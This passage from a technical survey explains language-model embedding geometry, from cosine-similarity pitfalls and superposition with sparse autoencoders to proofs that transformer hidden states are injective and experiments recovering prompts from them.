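The first term is the number of bits needed to name an item's group. For four items in two pairs, this is 1 bit. The second term measures how spread out the items in each group are in the model's embedding space. Lower scores are better, and with β = 1, the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning.

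The measure favours the models, however. K-means forms groups with a small spread, and the score measures spread in the same embedding space. People did not form their categories to be compact in that space, so their categories could score worse even if they were perfectly efficient by human standards of similarity. A fairer test would also score both groupings by human similarity judgements. Setting β = 1 is also arbitrary, because doubling every vector quadruples the second term without changing any group. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between L and scores on MMLU. The typicality result is better evidence that the models' embeddings lack some of the detail in human concepts, but it relies on cosine similarity.

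### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that cosine similarity can depend on a scaling that has no effect on a model's predictions. The paper studied linear recommendation models, which predict what a user will like from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. If we double one coordinate of every item vector and halve the same coordinate of every user vector, the predictions stay the same, but the cosines between items change.

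For example, the item vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Halving their second coordinate gives (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.6. Doubling it instead gives (1, 2) and (1, −2), with a cosine of −0.6. The same model can therefore make the two items look similar, unrelated or opposed.

Whether this happens depends on regularisation, the penalty on large weights during training. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two matrices, every such scaling is an equally good solution and the cosines are arbitrary. In one extreme case, Steck and colleagues found a scaling that gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as weight decay does, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which leave cosines unchanged. Even then, it is an open question whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

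Word2vec's objective also depends only on dot products between two sets of vectors, so the same rescaling leaves it unchanged, although training may favour one scale. The simplified version that Karkada and colleagues analysed has only one vector per word, so it does not allow this rescaling. In a transformer, later layers could compensate for rescaled embeddings, but normalisation and weight decay limit this freedom. Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, but their proofs cover only linear models.

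Queries and keys can be rescaled in the same way in many attention heads. Doubling some components of every query and halving the same components of every key changes the cosines but leaves the attention scores unchanged. If the head rotates its queries and keys, components that rotate together must be scaled by the same factor. The small cosines that Chen and colleagues measured may therefore partly reflect a choice of scale that does not affect attention.

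Word frequency causes a separate problem. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*) found that cosines between BERT's hidden states underestimate how similar frequent words are compared with human judgements, even after accounting for words with several meanings.

One remedy that Steck and colleagues suggest is to train the model on cosine similarity from the start. Another is to compare the model's predictions instead of its vectors. For word2vec, this would mean comparing two words by their dot products with every context vector, which rescaling does not affect.

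## How many features can one vector hold?

A language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 or more tokens but only a few thousand dimensions in its hidden states, which must also represent topics, grammatical roles and facts about the text. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store more than m features by letting their directions overlap. Superposition relies on sparsity, meaning that few features are present at any one time, whereas factorising co-occurrence counts saves space by dropping weak directions.

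### A toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in small networks trained on artificial data. Each input x is a list of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a hidden vector h with only m components, then tries to recover it:

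h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column w_i of W is the direction of feature i, and the network reads that feature by taking the dot product of h with w_i and adding a bias b_i. Training minimises the squared error of each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

When a network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. If all features are always present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stores all five. Without the ReLU, it stores only the two most important features at any sparsity.

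The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose a single number h records both whether a text mentions a dog and whether it is in French. Mentioning a dog adds 1 to h, and being in French subtracts 1. ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) then give both answers correctly unless a French text mentions a dog, because the two contributions cancel. If each feature is independently present in 5% of texts, this happens in one text out of 400.

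The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares decoders for this code. If each feature has probability p, the ReLU decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of a feature's variance, or about 95% here. No linear decoder explains more than half, however rare the features are. Researchers often test for a feature by training a linear decoder, or probe, on hidden states, and such a probe can do badly even when the vector holds the feature.

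The loss shows where the ReLU helps. If feature i is the only one present, at full strength, its overlap with feature j causes an error of

ReLU(w_i·w_j + b_j)²

Negative overlaps cause no error, and a slightly negative bias removes small positive ones too. Inputs with several features cause more error, but they become rare as sparsity rises. With five features at 95% sparsity, 90% of the inputs that contain any features contain only one.

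Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement of features changes abruptly as sparsity or importance varies, which they compare to a phase change in physics. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error for activation functions that are powers. The bounds are tight when features are very sparse.

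### Five features in a pentagon

When the five features are equally important and 95% sparse, the network arranges them as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a dot product of 0.31. All other pairs are 144° apart, with a dot product of −0.81. The table gives the readings for directions of length 1 and no bias:

| Features present at strength 1 | Reading of 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
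|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bias of −0.31 would remove the false readings in the first row, but it would also lower the correct one to 0.69. Making the directions 20% longer and changing the bias to −0.45 brings the correct reading back to 1. A feature at strength 0.5 then reads as 0.28, and one below 0.31 reads as 0. Elhage and colleagues observed milder versions of both adjustments in trained networks.

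The third row is worse because features 1 and 3 together produce exactly the same hidden vector as feature 2 alone at strength 0.62, so no decoder can use h to tell the two inputs apart. This adds little to the network's average error because features 1 and 3 rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues measure how much room a feature gets with

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i·w_j)²

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1. For the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31²) + 2(0.81²) = 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension. Each member of an opposite pair gets half a dimension. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features clustered at these and a few other fractions, but Elhage and colleagues suspect that such neat geometry is partly peculiar to the toy model.

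Features that tend to occur together end up at right angles when the vector has enough dimensions, and features that exclude each other end up pointing in opposite directions. The cosine between two feature directions may therefore depend on when the features occur, not on whether they have similar meanings.

### Counting nearly orthogonal directions

High-dimensional spaces have much more room for directions that overlap only slightly. Chen and colleagues use random sign vectors to prove this, as a step in their argument about attention. Each vector has D components, all equal to 1/√D or −1/√D, with the sign chosen by a coin flip. The dot product of two such vectors is the average of D random signs, with a standard deviation of 1/√D, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. They show that M unit vectors with no overlap larger than ξ exist whenever

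D ≥ 6 ln(2M)/ξ²

Solving for M gives ½ exp(Dξ²/6). For 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees about 460 directions at ξ = 0.1 and about 3.6 × 10¹¹ at ξ = 0.2.

The first figure is only a lower bound, since 4,096 perpendicular directions have no overlap at all. The proof allows more directions than the stated condition does. It shows that the probability that any pair overlaps by more than ξ is at most M² exp(−Dξ²/2), so a suitable set of M directions exists as long as this bound is below 1. At ξ = 0.1, that allows about 28,000 directions.

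A limit in the other direction comes from the Welch bound, which applies to any n unit vectors in m dimensions when n exceeds m. At least one pair must overlap by

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

or more. For 50,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.015.

### Interference adds up

Small overlaps between pairs do not guarantee a clean reading, because every feature that is present contributes. For directions of length 1, the dot product that reads feature i is

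w_i·h = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j (w_i·w_j)

If k other features are present at strength 1, the sum can be as large as kξ. With ξ = 0.1, ten features could make an absent one look fully present. For random directions, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of about √(k/D).

Suppose a model gives a million features random directions in 4,096 dimensions and counts a feature as present if it reads above 0.5:

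| Features present | Standard deviation of interference | Absent features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | almost certainly none |
| 50 | 0.11 | about 3 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 |
| 200 | 0.22 | about 12,000 |

The same million directions work well for 25 features at a time but fail for 200, so a vector's capacity depends on how many features occur together and how much error is acceptable.

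The failure occurs even though the vector has enough bits to identify the features. Specifying which 100 of a million features are present takes about 1,470 bits, and 4,096 components at 16 bits each hold 65,536. A better decoder can therefore recover more from the same vector.

Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists from few measurements, provides such decoders. Basis pursuit considers all features at once and picks the list with the smallest total strength that reproduces the vector:

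minimise Σ_i |x_i| subject to Wx = h

It recovers every list with at most k features present if W nearly preserves the length of any list with at most 2k nonzero values:

(1 − δ)|x|² ≤ |Wx|² ≤ (1 + δ)|x|²

for a small enough δ. This is the restricted isometry property. Two lists with k features each differ in at most 2k places, so the property ensures that they produce different vectors. The pentagon fails this test for k = 2, since features 1 and 3 can imitate feature 2.

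A random W has the property with high probability once m is at least a constant times k log(n/k). For 100 features out of a million, k ln(n/k) is about 920. Shi and colleagues explain that a single linear readout needs a width that grows roughly as k², which is 10,000 here, if it has to work for every combination of k features. Both figures leave out constants, so only the difference in growth rates is reliable.

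Transformer layers read the residual stream through linear projections followed by simple nonlinear functions, rather than by running basis pursuit, so they may be able to use far fewer features than an ideal decoder could recover. Computing new features is also harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) that, for a family of logical tasks, a network of width m and fixed depth can compute at most about m²/log m yes-or-no outputs, even though the number of dimensions needed to store the outputs grows only logarithmically with how many there are.

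### Sparse autoencoders as decoders

Compressed sensing assumes that we know W. In a trained language model, nobody knows the feature directions or even how many there are. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to learn the directions from a large collection of hidden states. It expands each hidden state h into a longer list z, whose entries researchers call latents, and rebuilds h from them:

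z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

ĥ = Σ_i z_i d_i

Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_i z_i. The second term pushes most latents to zero, so each hidden state uses only a few of the directions d_i. It also makes the remaining latents too small. If a hidden state is a times a single direction of length 1, the loss is lowest when that direction's latent is a − λ/2 instead of a.

z has the same form as the readout in the toy model, one linear map followed by a ReLU. The guarantees for basis pursuit therefore do not apply to it, even if training finds the right directions.

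Unlike an embedding table, an autoencoder gives the hidden state a code with a length and a decoder. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) credits Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) with this view, in which a good autoencoder balances accurate reconstruction against a short description. Suppose an autoencoder has a million latents, uses 100 for each hidden state and records the strength of each in 8 bits. The description takes about 2,270 bits, compared with 65,536 for the hidden state itself. But the latents' directions take up about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, so the code saves space only after about a million hidden states, and only if the reconstruction error is acceptable.

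Bereska and colleagues used autoencoders to measure superposition. They computed each latent's share p_i of the total activation over many inputs, then defined the number of effective features as

F = exp(H(p))

with the entropy H in natural units. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition. Five equally used latents in a layer of two neurons give F = 5 and a ratio of 2.5.

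To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features into five neurons, at different sparsities. The values they obtained through autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with values they computed directly from the toy models' weights. They also compressed small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence. The ratio rose to about 1 and stopped there, and compressing the models further made them fail. They attribute this limit to a lack of sparsity, since such tasks use the same features on nearly every input.

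In Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active in one early feed-forward layer. Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features there in one part of their paper and 10,000 in another, or roughly 11 or 20 per neuron. With a weak sparsity penalty, the count in a test network kept growing as they enlarged the autoencoder. They recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings rather than as an absolute count.

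Their interpretation of F as the number of neurons needed to avoid interference is also questionable. If one of five features accounts for 96% of the activation and the others for 1% each, F is only 1.25. Storing five independent features without overlap still takes five dimensions, however rarely some of them occur.

### Superposition and model size

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, provided much of the early evidence for superposition in real networks, but they can also occur without it. Rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45° from the neuron axes makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the directions still don't overlap. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also cites a finding that polysemantic neurons can arise from regularisation or noise.

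In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for another sign of superposition in how prediction error falls as models get wider. They trained a version of the toy model with up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others. They controlled how many features shared dimensions by changing the weight decay (a term that shrinks weights during training).

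With little superposition, the error comes from the features the network drops. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the error falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the error by only 13%. With strong superposition, the network stores every feature and the error comes from overlaps. The square of a typical overlap is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the error. This scaling held for a wide range of frequency distributions, though the error fell faster when α was above about 1.5.

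They then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as its direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. After they subtracted a part of the prediction error that does not depend on model size, the rest fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

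The overlaps are weak evidence that training packs token directions efficiently, because random vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The exponents are more informative, since explanations based on dropped features predict that they depend on the data. But the wider models in these families are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that errors made by the layers also contribute, and their explanation works only if these errors shrink at a similar rate. They did not vary superposition in a language model, so the causal evidence comes only from the toy model.

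### Objections to the dictionary picture

A sparse autoencoder describes a hidden state as a short list of separate features, each with one direction and a strength. Some concepts do not fit this format. Engels and colleagues (2024), cited by Bereska and colleagues, found that language models arrange some time-related concepts in circles. If a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle, the directions for Monday and Tuesday have a dot product of 0.62. In the toy model this would be interference, but here it reflects that the two days are adjacent. An autoencoder with one latent for each day could reconstruct the vectors well, but its list of active latents would not include the order of the days. A dictionary could represent the order by using planes as well as single directions, but this requires discovering which directions belong together.

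Autoencoders also leave part of each hidden state unexplained, which researchers call dark matter. A reconstruction can look better than it is because the usual score is based on squared lengths. If a reconstruction accounts for 90% of a hidden state's squared length, the missing part still has about 32% (√0.1) of the original vector's length.

Whether the missing part matters depends on how the model uses it. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tests this by replacing hidden activations with their reconstructions and checking whether the model can still do its task. It also tests the model with only the reconstruction error. If the autoencoder captured everything relevant, the model should then be unable to do the task.

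Makelov and colleagues tested autoencoders on a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". For comparison, they built a dictionary from labels for the two names and their order. The autoencoders' latents were interpretable but less effective than the labelled dictionary at changing the model's answer. When two relevant properties differed slightly in strength, the autoencoders tended to learn only the stronger one. They also split yes-or-no properties into many latents without a clear meaning. The researchers reproduced both problems in toy models whose true features they knew, so the training method can cause these problems even when a correct dictionary exists.

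Interpretable latents may not require learned directions. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who constrained autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. Similarly, a language model with random weights has learned nothing, but it still produces different hidden states for different tokens, so an autoencoder could find a latent that responds only to "dog". A readable description of a latent is therefore weak evidence that the model learned or uses that feature.

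Defenders of sparse autoencoders can point to intervention experiments, which are harder to pass by accident. Bereska and colleagues cite experiments in which changing a latent changed a model's behaviour in a predictable way. Shi and colleagues rank such evidence above evidence that a feature is present, and give the highest rank to descriptions that correctly predict the effects of new interventions. A large enough change to the activations in almost any direction will alter a model's output, so these experiments also need random vectors of the same length as a control.

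Even a correct dictionary would leave the model's weights hard to interpret. If a later layer reads the feature "dog" and the direction for "French" overlaps with it, the weights also appear to connect "French" to that layer, even if the connection does nothing useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such accidental connections a central obstacle to understanding a whole model. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by explaining one prediction at a time, because only the features present in the input can interfere.

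## Can the input be recovered from a hidden state?

A hidden state can determine more of the text than a given decoder can read from it, so we should ask about the two separately. If no two prompts ever led to the same last hidden state, that one vector would identify the whole prompt, contrary to the compression claim that hidden states drop detail.

### Why two prompts almost never share a state

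A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, in a transformer that reads text from left to right, the map from the prompt to the last token's final hidden state is injective with probability one over the random starting weights. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

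The first step concerns the components of the model. A function is real-analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials, exponentials and smooth activation functions such as GELU all qualify, and so does a whole transformer built from them. For two different prompts s and s′, let r be the last-token state and θ the weights, and define

h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

This function is real-analytic too, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. We can rule out the first case by finding one choice of weights that gives the prompts different hidden states. If their last tokens differ, we can switch off the layers so that the state is the token embedding plus the position embedding. If the prompts differ only at earlier positions, we can make one head attend almost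 entirely to the first of those positions.

For example, suppose the hidden state at "barked" is e_barked + w·e_dog after "dog" and e_barked + w·e_cat after "cat", where w is a single weight. The two states differ by w(e_dog − e_cat), which is zero only if w is 0 or the two embeddings are identical.

The second step is initialisation. Random starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, which gives probability zero to any set without volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

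The third step shows that training preserves this property. A gradient descent update moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss. The update can stretch and fold the space of weights, but it cannot map a region with positive volume onto a set with zero volume. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after any finite number of updates.

The theorem covers untrained networks too, so it cannot show whether training turns hidden states into a lossy compression of the text, as some theories claim. It also sets no minimum distance between two states, so a difference in the hundredth decimal place would satisfy it.

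One can also build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer and describes where it stops applying. The formal argument does not cover models with ReLU, which has a kink at zero, or training that clips gradients or updates the weights at low precision. On a real computer, the possible weights form a finite grid, so a set of weights with no volume does not necessarily have probability zero.

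### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also tested trained models from six families. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found none. The table gives the smallest distance between any two states:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
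|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The distances grow with depth. Von Strauss found similar growth in Llama 3 and Qwen models, and attributes it to hidden states getting longer from layer to layer. When the distances were corrected for length, the separation was roughly the same in all layers, so the growth does not mean that deeper layers separate prompts better.

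Random web texts rarely resemble each other, so Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a harder test. They took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting states. For Gemma 3 1B, this gave about 343 billion pairs, again with no collisions. But these tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

Rounding the hidden states can create collisions. Von Strauss proves that if the smallest distance between states is m, they stay distinct when each moves by less than m/2. Rounding each of d components to the nearest multiple of δ moves a state by at most √d·δ/2, so a step δ below m/√d avoids collisions. For the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 4,096 components and m = 0.62, the limit on δ is about 0.01. For the first layer, it is about 0.000016.

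This bound covers the worst case, so coarser rounding often causes no collisions in practice. With up to 100,000 texts, von Strauss found no collisions when rounding hidden states to 8 bits per component and a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The 4-bit Llama model in the table is different because its weights are rounded, and its hidden states can still take many values.

Von Strauss also reports that separation shrinks as prompts get longer, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues found that distances in GPT-2 level off. These results are compatible because von Strauss divides the distance by the number of tokens that differ between two prompts. Longer prompts usually differ in more places, so this ratio can fall even if the distances do not.

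### Recovering a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues turned their theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and repeats the search for the second position, and so on.

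SIPIT recovers a prompt one token at a time, in order, so a 20-token GPT-2 prompt takes at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million. Searching over whole prompts would mean considering about 10⁹⁴ possibilities, since GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. SIPIT also uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 20-token prompts, ten of them random strings of tokens, it recovered every token in GPT-2 Small and took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with over an hour when tokens were tried in random order. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

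These results provide little evidence about how much information a single state contains, because once the earlier tokens are known, the state at each position is only needed to identify one more token. This is trivial before the first layer, where the state is just that token's embedding, and the residual stream carries that embedding into later layers. Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient algorithm for recovering the input from the last state alone. They conclude that a service storing hidden states is in effect storing its users' text, which is well supported when the service stores the states at all positions.

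A different search on the same kind of data shows how much success depends on the method. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also used GPT-2 Small and its last-layer states at every position. For each position, they adjusted an artificial embedding by gradient descent until the model produced nearly the right state. Only then did they test the real tokens with the closest embeddings. All prompts had ten tokens:

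| Text | Gradient steps | Tokens tested | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 10.0% |
| web pages | 600 | 100 | 35.0% |
| web pages | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| web pages | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

The limits in the table are maximums, and the search often stopped sooner, but the best setting allowed it to test a fifth of the vocabulary at each position. The search did better on single tokens than on whole prompts, because one wrong token makes the whole prompt wrong and can cause errors in the tokens after it. In the 66.9% setting, it got about 88% of tokens right, with 542 wrong across 450 prompts. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while the most thorough gradient search took 30.6 seconds and recovered 96%.

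Most failures involved frequent tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the tokens' embeddings, which lie so close together that a small error leads to the wrong neighbour. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, so the overall recovery rate understates the privacy risk. An attacker can tell which reconstructions failed without seeing the original text, because feeding a wrong token back into the model does not reproduce the target state.

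### Reading the last state alone

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tried to recover text from the hidden state of its last token alone. They trained a small network to convert this state into input vectors for a second language model, which wrote out the text. The method recovered about half of the words in 16-token Wikipedia passages. The ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 depending on the models.

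Recovery got worse as the input got longer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was about 0.60 with 8 tokens and 0.36 with 64. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 0.46 with 16 tokens to 0.30 with 128, and was still 0.30 with 256. The overlap at these lengths may come largely from words common to most passages. The general topic survived better than the wording. In one example, a list of films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards was recovered as a list for the 80th, with 14 films instead of 18.

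The second language model can also guess plausible text without using the state. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues trained the system on states paired with unrelated texts, and its performance collapsed. The states therefore contain much of what the system recovered. The scores are only a lower limit on what the states contain, because a better decoder might recover more.

### More prompts than vectors

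Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states lossless. We can test this word by counting. The last-token state of Llama 3.1 8B holds 65,536 bits (4,096 components at 16 bits each), while naming one of the model's 128,000 tokens takes about 17. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the general limit on the number of tokens L:

L ≤ d·b / log₂|V|

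where d is the number of components, b the bits per component and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Here the limit is about 3,860 tokens. Beyond that length there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some different prompts must share exactly the same state, whatever the weights are.

This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that hidden states consist of real numbers. A single real number has infinitely many digits, so it could encode every book ever written. With 16-bit numbers, the last-token state of Llama 3.1 8B cannot be lossless for every prompt the model accepts, because prompts can be about 128,000 tokens long and there are more possible prompts than possible states.

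Most of the prompts in this count are meaningless strings of tokens, and real text is more predictable. If each token of ordinary text carries 3 bits of information given the words before it, 65,536 bits would be enough for about 22,000 tokens, still far below the model's maximum. The limit does not affect SIPIT, because each new token comes with a new state of 65,536 bits.

### Packing a text into one vector

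Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text a model can read out of a single vector. They froze the model, placed one trainable vector in front of a text, and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model predicted each token of the text correctly. They repeated this for every text and counted a length as successful if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens. The table gives the longest successful lengths in tokens:

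| Model | Books | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 792 |

Fan fiction published after the models' release gave nearly the same results as the books, so the models were not relying on memorised text. During the test, the model was given the correct earlier tokens when it predicted each new token. A 99% success rate on 1,568 tokens allows about 15 mistakes, so "lossless" is slightly too strong here as well.

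How much text can be reconstructed from one vector depends on how unpredictable the text is to the model, not on its length. Kuratov and colleagues added up the bits needed to encode a text with the model alone, without the vector. If this total was below a threshold specific to the model, the text could be reconstructed from one vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector reduced the total by about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words, which is about 7% of the 65,536 bits in the vector. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

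The researchers optimised these input vectors for one purpose, whereas an ordinary hidden state comes from reading the text and serves to predict the next token. The experiment shows that a vector of this size can store over a thousand tokens in a form that a language model can use, but not that the last-token state of a 1,568-token prompt stores the prompt this way.

### Present but hard to read

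If different prompts always lead to different last-token states, the last-token state contains every fact about the prompt. The mutual information between the prompt and the state is then the same at every layer where this holds, so we can't use it to determine which facts are easy to read from the state.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, address this by limiting the decoder. Let 𝒱 be a set of allowed decoders, such as all linear ones. Each decoder f turns an observation x into probabilities for a target Y, and 𝒱 must also allow decoders that ignore x. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the average cost of the best allowed decoder:

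H_𝒱(Y|X) = min over f in 𝒱 of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing X:

I_𝒱(X→Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|X)

where H_𝒱(Y) is the cost without any observation. If 𝒱 contains every possible decoder, this equals Shannon's mutual information. For linear decoders that predict a number with Gaussian errors of fixed size, it is proportional to the share of variance explained by linear regression.

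A small example shows how a layer can make a fact easier to read without adding information. Suppose one component of a hidden state is 1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, and another does the same for the verb. The fact we want is whether the two agree. A feed-forward layer then adds a third component, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂):

| Text | Subject, x₁ | Verb, x₂ | Agree? | New component |
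|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog barks" | 1 | 1 | yes | 2 |
| "dogs bark" | −1 | −1 | yes | 2 |
| "dog bark" | 1 | −1 | no | 0 |
| "dogs barks" | −1 | 1 | no | 0 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the first two components together determine the answer, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ separates "yes" from "no". The best linear decoder gives both answers a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits. With the new component added, a linear decoder only has to check whether that component is above 1, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information stays at 1 bit.

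This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which applies to mutual information. Similarly, *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that features computed from a text can only make existing information more usable. Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high mutual information with a target but little usable information if it encodes the target in a highly nonlinear way.

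Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails to find information in a hidden state, the information is still present. For facts about the prompt, this follows from injectivity. But these facts are also present in the hidden states of an untrained network, so their presence does not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. A linear probe measures what linear decoders can use, which is better evidence of what later layers can easily read. The results of Zhao and colleagues also depend on their decoder. They recovered the most from layers 10 to 15 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, so the wording was easiest for their system to read there.

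Usable information is also easier to estimate than Shannon information, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from samples is close to the true value if the set of decoders is not too complex. However, every result depends on the choice of decoders. A powerful enough decoder could compute subject-verb agreement by itself, and we would then learn little about what the layer had done.

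### Deeper layers take more bits

The same distinction helps explain a surprising result about compressing hidden states. Suppose a phone runs the first layers of a model and sends the hidden states to a server that runs the rest. In *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) trained GPT-2 Small together with a compressor for these hidden states. Training minimised a weighted sum of the number of bits sent and the error in predicting the next token.

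With the model split after the third of its 12 layers, 150 bits per token were enough to match the perplexity of the uncompressed model, which sends 12,288 bits per token. Deeper splits needed more bits for the same perplexity. The same trend appeared in Pythia 160M and in an image transformer, but not in ResNet 34, an image network without attention, where deeper splits needed fewer bits.

The extra bits at deeper layers reflect the limits of the compressor, not an increase in information. The data processing inequality rules out such an increase, since deeper hidden states are a function of earlier ones, but it limits only the best possible code. The phone could send the text itself, which takes about 16 bits per token with GPT-2's vocabulary, and let the server run all the layers. Even the 150-bit code is therefore nearly ten times longer than necessary.

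De Andrade and colleagues express this with usable information. The compressor predicts a probability for each value it has to send, and improbable values take more bits. Its average cost is

H_𝒱(Y) = H(Y) + gap

where H(Y) is the true entropy and the gap is the cost of using imperfect probabilities. They offer two reasons for the rising cost. One is that hidden states spread out with depth. If the compressor rounds K components to whole numbers and models them as Gaussian, its cost is at most about

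½ log₂((2πe)^K |Σ|)

where |Σ| is the determinant of their covariance matrix, which measures the volume they spread over. Doubling the spread of one component adds one bit to this limit, even if the component carries no new information.

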